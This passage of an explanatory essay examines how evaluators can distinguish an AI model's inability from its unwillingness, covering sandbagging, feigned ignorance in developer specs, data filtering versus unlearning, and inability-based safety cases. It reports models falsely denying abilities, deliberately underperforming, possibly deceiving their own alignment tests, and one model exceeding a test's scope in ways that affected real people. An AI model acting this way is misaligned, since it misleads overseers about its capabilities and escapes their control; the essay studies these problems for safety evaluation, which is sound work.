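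Lee makes no claim about what causes the pattern or how common it is in other models. The sensitive questions were about the provider and its policies, not harmful tasks, so a model might respond differently to a request for a weapon. The name "learned incapacity" is slightly misleading because, on Lee's account, the model keeps the skill and learns only to withhold it.

### What developers ask of their models

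Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its general-access models, allows Claude to decline all or part of a task without giving reasons. But it says Claude should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that Claude can't do better. It also treats secretly withholding effort as a safety problem.

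Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule for Claude, although the constitution doesn't make it one. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, and it shouldn't mislead people with statements that are technically true. By this standard, "I can't search GitHub" would be a bad answer if the real reason was the rotten fish.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI also wants its models to be forthright about their capabilities. If a user asks why the model won't write erotica, OpenAI considers a bare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" a bad reply and prefers one that mentions the company's policies. In the same version, OpenAI tells models not to pursue goals covertly unless someone has explicitly instructed them to, a rule that seems to cover most hidden underperformance.

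The two documents differ most over dangerous knowledge. When a model can't answer straightforwardly without revealing hazardous information, OpenAI wants it to answer "as if it did not know the information". In one example, a user asks whether combining three chemicals in a certain order has any use, hoping to confirm that they make a weapon, and the approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any. Anthropic allows Claude to withhold hazardous information, but a false claim of ignorance would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule against lying.

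OpenAI has a serious reason for this exception. If a model refuses only when the user has guessed correctly, each refusal confirms the guess. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰). But a model could also avoid revealing anything by refusing all such questions. OpenAI approves of this when a user asks whether a particular word appears in the model's confidential instructions, and it generally ranks refusing above lying. However, the model would then refuse more harmless questions.

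The exception means that a perfectly obedient model might deny having the knowledge an evaluator wants to measure. But keeping up the pretence across many questions may be harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions after telling them to ignore what they knew about later events. They still did better than models that really lacked the information. A model that feigns ignorance of a dangerous subject may likewise reveal its knowledge on related questions.

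According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to its rules added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed some outdated guidance, so the wording from October 2025 may no longer apply. Neither company promises that its models will behave as intended. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

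### How much is the model's word worth?

What a model says about its competence is useful evidence only if able and unable models tend to say different things. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can and can't answer questions about nerve agents. Safety training might lead 90% of able models and 95% of unable ones to reply "I can't help with that." After hearing this reply, she should put the probability that the model is unable at

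0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%,

which is hardly more than the 50% she started with. If the task were translating a poem into Welsh, perhaps only 5% of able models would say that they couldn't do it, compared with 60% of unable ones. The same reply would then raise the probability to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%.

"I can" is usually easier to check, because the evaluator can ask for a demonstration. Without one, it is also weak evidence. Haiku offered to find GitHub projects, though it had no way to search for them, and some models have wrongly said yes when researchers asked whether they had been sandbagging. A model that says it could describe how to make a nerve agent, but won't, may be overestimating itself. The evaluator should still investigate. If the claim is false, she will have wasted some time, but wrongly believing "I can't" might lead a developer to leave out a safeguard.

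She could try to gauge how far to trust the model by comparing its statements with its performance on harmless tasks. Suppose the model says it can't do 50 of these tasks but does ten of them when she insists. Then at least 20% of its denials were false. She can't assume the figure is the same for harmful tasks, because Claude 3 Sonnet's denials depended on whether the subject was unpleasant. She would learn more by asking about pairs of tasks that need the same skill, one harmless and one harmful. If the model says it has the skill for one task but not the other, at least one of its statements is false, and its performance on the harmless task will show which.

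## What evidence would show that the competence is missing?

A model's own "I can't" is weak evidence that it lacks a harmful skill, so an evaluator needs better evidence. Showing that a model lacks a skill is harder than showing that it has it. Harding and Sharadin count a model as able to do a task if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. An evaluator can therefore prove ability by finding one such set, but to prove inability she would have to rule out every set, and nobody can test them all.

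An evaluator can search for a competence and fail to find it, or she can look at how the developer trained the model and argue that it never had a chance to learn the skill. The first method is like looking for a book on a library's shelves. Finding the book proves that the library has it. Checking every likely shelf without finding it gives good reason to think that the library doesn't, but a reader may have put the book back in the wrong place. The second method is like checking the purchase records, which may show that the library never bought a copy.

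### What a failed search is worth

Sixty honest failures put a limit on a model's success rate, but only for the wording and tools that the evaluator used. It matters more how good she is at bringing out skills that are there. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a model has a skill and that it doesn't, and her method of elicitation works on 70% of the models that have it. If the method brings out nothing, the probability that this model has the skill falls to

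0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23%.

If three methods of the same quality all fail, and their failures are independent, the 0.3 becomes 0.3³, or 0.027, and the probability falls to about 2.6%. But three methods that rely on the same poor worked examples will tend to fail on the same models, so the probability may stay close to 23%.

The evaluator can estimate the 70% by trying her method on models she knows are hiding a skill, such as the password-locked models. The estimate may be too high, because the skills in these models may be unusually easy to bring out.

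Researchers can also search the network itself. Barez and colleagues describe one method that uses a probe, a small program trained to recover a piece of information from the network's internal activity. They warn researchers to interpret such findings carefully, and a network may contain information that it never uses. Like other failed searches, a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

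### Is harming a separate skill from healing?

It would be easier to test for a harmful skill if it also showed in harmless work. In Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle gives a reason to expect that it would. Heat can only make things hot, he writes, but medicine can produce either health or disease, because medicine is a kind of knowledge, and the account that explains health also explains its absence. A doctor who understands how a drug steadies the heart has some idea of how it could stop one. Since the same knowledge can lead to opposite results, something else has to settle which one the doctor brings about, and Aristotle says this is desire or choice.

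His distinction is close to the one between competence and willingness. If it holds for AI models, a developer who makes a model good at medicine also makes it good at poisoning, and can only try to train it not to poison anyone. An evaluator could then measure the model's competence at poisoning by testing its competence at medicine.

How far Aristotle is right depends on the subject. His view fits software well, since an engineer who repairs a flaw and a criminal who exploits it both have to find it, although a working attack takes further steps that a repair doesn't. It fits poisons less well, since a doctor may know what dose of a drug is fatal without knowing how to make the drug or give it to someone unnoticed. Aristotle thought that medicine is about health in its own right and about disease only incidentally. Most harmful competences probably share a large part with harmless work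 but also require an extra part, which may be small but is indispensable.

Testing the skills that a harmful task shares with harmless ones can help to show inability. Suppose that making a certain toxin requires planning a 40-step laboratory procedure, and that a model never gets past step 15 when it plans harmless procedures of that length. Unless there is an easier way to make the toxin, the model can't plan its production either, and the evaluator can conclude this without asking about toxins. She would have learned less if the model had planned the harmless procedures perfectly, because it might still lack whatever else the toxin requires. She still has to show that the model is unable, rather than unwilling, to plan the harmless procedures, but she can test this as often as she likes, and the model has little reason to refuse.

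### Estimating a dangerous skill from harmless tasks

Voudouris and colleagues hope to use a model's performance on harmless tasks to estimate how well it would do on a dangerous task with the same structure, not just whether it could do the task. In terms of their formula, p(v | π, θ), an evaluator can choose situations π that give the model no reason to refuse and vary only the demands of the task.

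Their example of a capability is arithmetic, where v is a correct final answer. The evaluator first decides what might make a sum hard, such as the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. She then varies these features and records how often the model is right. The resulting curve shows, for instance, the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds.

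She has to define difficulty before she sees any results. If "hard" only means "models get it wrong", then models fail at hard sums by definition, and she can't tell how hard a new sum will be. Voudouris and colleagues compare an ordinary benchmark score to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". This figure tends to rise as the tea gets hotter, but it gives no basis for predicting what hotter tea would do.

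For cyberattacks, they suggest that the relevant demands may include the complexity of the chain of exploits, the novelty of the flaw and the amount of specialist knowledge required. Suppose an evaluator builds harmless puzzles in which a model must solve a chain of linked problems in a practice program. The model completes 77% of the chains with 5 links, 60% of those with 10 and 36% of those with 20. These results fit a model that gets each link right 95% of the time, so that

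P(success on n links) = 0.95ⁿ.

For a real attack with 40 links, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

The prediction depends on the attack differing from the puzzles only in length. Suppose three of the attack's 40 links require specialist facts, and the model has a 10% chance of knowing each one. The success rate is then 0.95³⁷ × 0.1³, or about 0.015%, which is less than a hundredth of the first estimate. The curve might also change shape beyond 20 links, because the model could lose track of long chains or get better at noticing and correcting its own mistakes. We can't tell from the harmless results which of these is true.

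Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a task hard for a language model. Without one, the evaluator is largely guessing when she chooses the structure that harmless and harmful tasks are supposed to share. She can at least check her formula safely, by predicting the results for harmless chains of 40 links and then running them. If the prediction fails, she has no reason to trust the formula for the attack. If it succeeds, the main remaining doubt is about the extra part, which harmless tasks don't test.

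### A model that never read the papers

A developer can try to make sure that a model lacks the extra part by keeping it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be useful for making weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model's data was unfiltered. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

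O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions that experts had written as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when chance was 25%, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their knowledge of other subjects didn't noticeably suffer.

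This is some evidence against a strong reading of Aristotle, since a model can apparently lack dangerous knowledge and still keep most of its harmless knowledge. But the questions tested facts, which a filter can remove more easily than a general skill such as planning an experiment. To remove everything that might help someone plan a harmful experiment, a filter would also have to remove much of ordinary science.

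The researchers next retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. If the knowledge had been in the weights all along, it should have come back much sooner. A wealthy attacker might still be able to teach these models the subject, since the retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips and such an attacker could afford thousands of times as much.

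O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the filtered models more ignorant by training them on false statements about the same biology. This often raised the models' test scores, although false statements shouldn't have taught them the right answers. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions. An evaluator who saw a retrained model's score rise could therefore wrongly conclude that it had known the answers all along.

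### Never learned or taught to forget

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer with a finished model may try to make it forget a subject instead, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a related technique called circuit breaking, which aims to scramble a network's processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of other text alone. They tested the two kinds of protection under several conditions:

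| Condition | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from memory | Low scores | Low scores |
| The same, after further training on unrelated text | Scores stay low | Scores soon rise |
| A passage containing the answer comes with the question | High scores | Low scores |
| The passage, after retraining on the subject | High scores | High scores |

Questions answered from memory don't distinguish the filtered models from the circuit-broken ones. The circuit-broken models even scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice version, so an evaluator might have thought they knew less. After both were trained on text unrelated to biology, only the circuit-broken models improved. That text can't have taught them the answers, so they must have had the knowledge already, and the training only undid whatever was suppressing it.

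O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of retraining or fewer have consistently undone existing protections against tampering. They also quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a skill and leaves the skill itself in place. A model that has "unlearned" a subject therefore often still has knowledge that brief retraining can recover. A low score after unlearning shows that the model doesn't currently give the answers, but not that it lacks the knowledge.

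When given the passage, the filtered models did well, because they could read and reason and had lacked only the facts. The circuit-broken models did badly even though the passage contained the answer. On this test, the models that had learned the subject therefore looked less able than the ones that hadn't. The filtered models really can't answer from memory, but anyone can get around that by giving them the right paper.

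O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can find the paper may not gain much from the model, since he could read the paper himself. This is probably true of a trained biologist, but a beginner might not understand the paper and would gain a good deal from a model that could explain it. These models were also small, and a much stronger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science that the filter left in.

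### Which version of the model counts?

A developer who wants to show that a model can't do something has to choose which version to test, because almost any model would look harmless if tested as released, with all its filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards on released models. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Mythos 5 with these safeguards switched off.

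A model may still refuse after its filters are switched off, so a helpful-only version is usually better for testing a claim of inability, as long as that version isn't deliberately underperforming and is otherwise as capable as the finished model.

Tests without safeguards have their own risks. In the UK institute's test, the model also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic has since paused many of its evaluations that give models internet access. The pause is sensible, but a model that could do more with internet access may now look less able than it is.

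Anthropic also advises developers to measure both how readily a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, rather than relying on refusal rates alone. Both measurements concern the model's willingness to do a task and don't show whether it has the competence to do it.

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, draws a similar line. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Voudouris and colleagues cite it as an example of the growing demand for assessments of both capabilities and propensities. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists the two separately as possible sources of large-scale risk. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, and the propensities include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Under this scheme, a company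 can't treat a model's refusals as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

Companies that sign the Code also agree to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including because of sandbagging, and to match the elicitation efforts of people who might misuse it. They agree to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. These are good rules for elicitation, but they don't specify how many failed attempts are enough to show that a capability is absent, and companies largely set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

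### When safety rests on inability

Developers also use inability to argue that a model is safe. If a catastrophe would require skills the model lacks, the model won't cause one, whatever its aims or instructions. This argument is strong when its premises are true, because nobody has to work out what the model is inclined to do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then presents evidence about their alignment and the safeguards around them.

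METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR states that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions didn't change before publication.

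Anthropic and METR thus agreed about how dangerous the models were but not about why. The reason matters for the next model. If good training made the July models safe, the same training might also make a stronger model safe. But if they were safe because they weren't capable enough to do much harm, a stronger model could be dangerous even if Anthropic trained it the same way.

The evidence can also be circular. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model is unable to undermine the tests of its own alignment. If the evidence comes from other tests, a model that could deceive evaluators might have deceived them there too. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation helps to avoid this problem. For example, a model that keeps failing at long tasks even when developers train it hard to succeed at them is probably not pretending.

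The argument that a model is safe because it can't do a dangerous task can quickly stop being true as models improve. Suppose a model succeeds at such a task once in 1,000 attempts, and each new release multiplies the odds of success by four. Over the next five releases, the success rate rises to 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 20% and 51%. After the second of these releases, an evaluator who ran 60 attempts would have about a 39% chance of seeing no successes. Three releases later, the model would succeed about half the time. An evaluator who waits for clear successes before abandoning the argument may have little time to put other protections in place.

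Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the tests no longer show what the models can't do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated, and its argument that the model wasn't capable enough relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. After seeing later evidence, METR accepted that the model wasn't capable enough.

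According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

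In cybersecurity, OpenAI no longer claims that its newest models lack dangerous abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both November 2026 models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra also meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but Sol doesn't, so OpenAI can still argue that Sol is safe in that area because it lacks the ability. For the other risks, OpenAI has to rely on safeguards and the models' unwillingness.

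Even if a model never changes, the argument that it is unable to do a harmful task can stop holding if someone gives it the documents or tools it lacks. A developer who relies on that argument to release the model's weights is assuming that nobody will do this.
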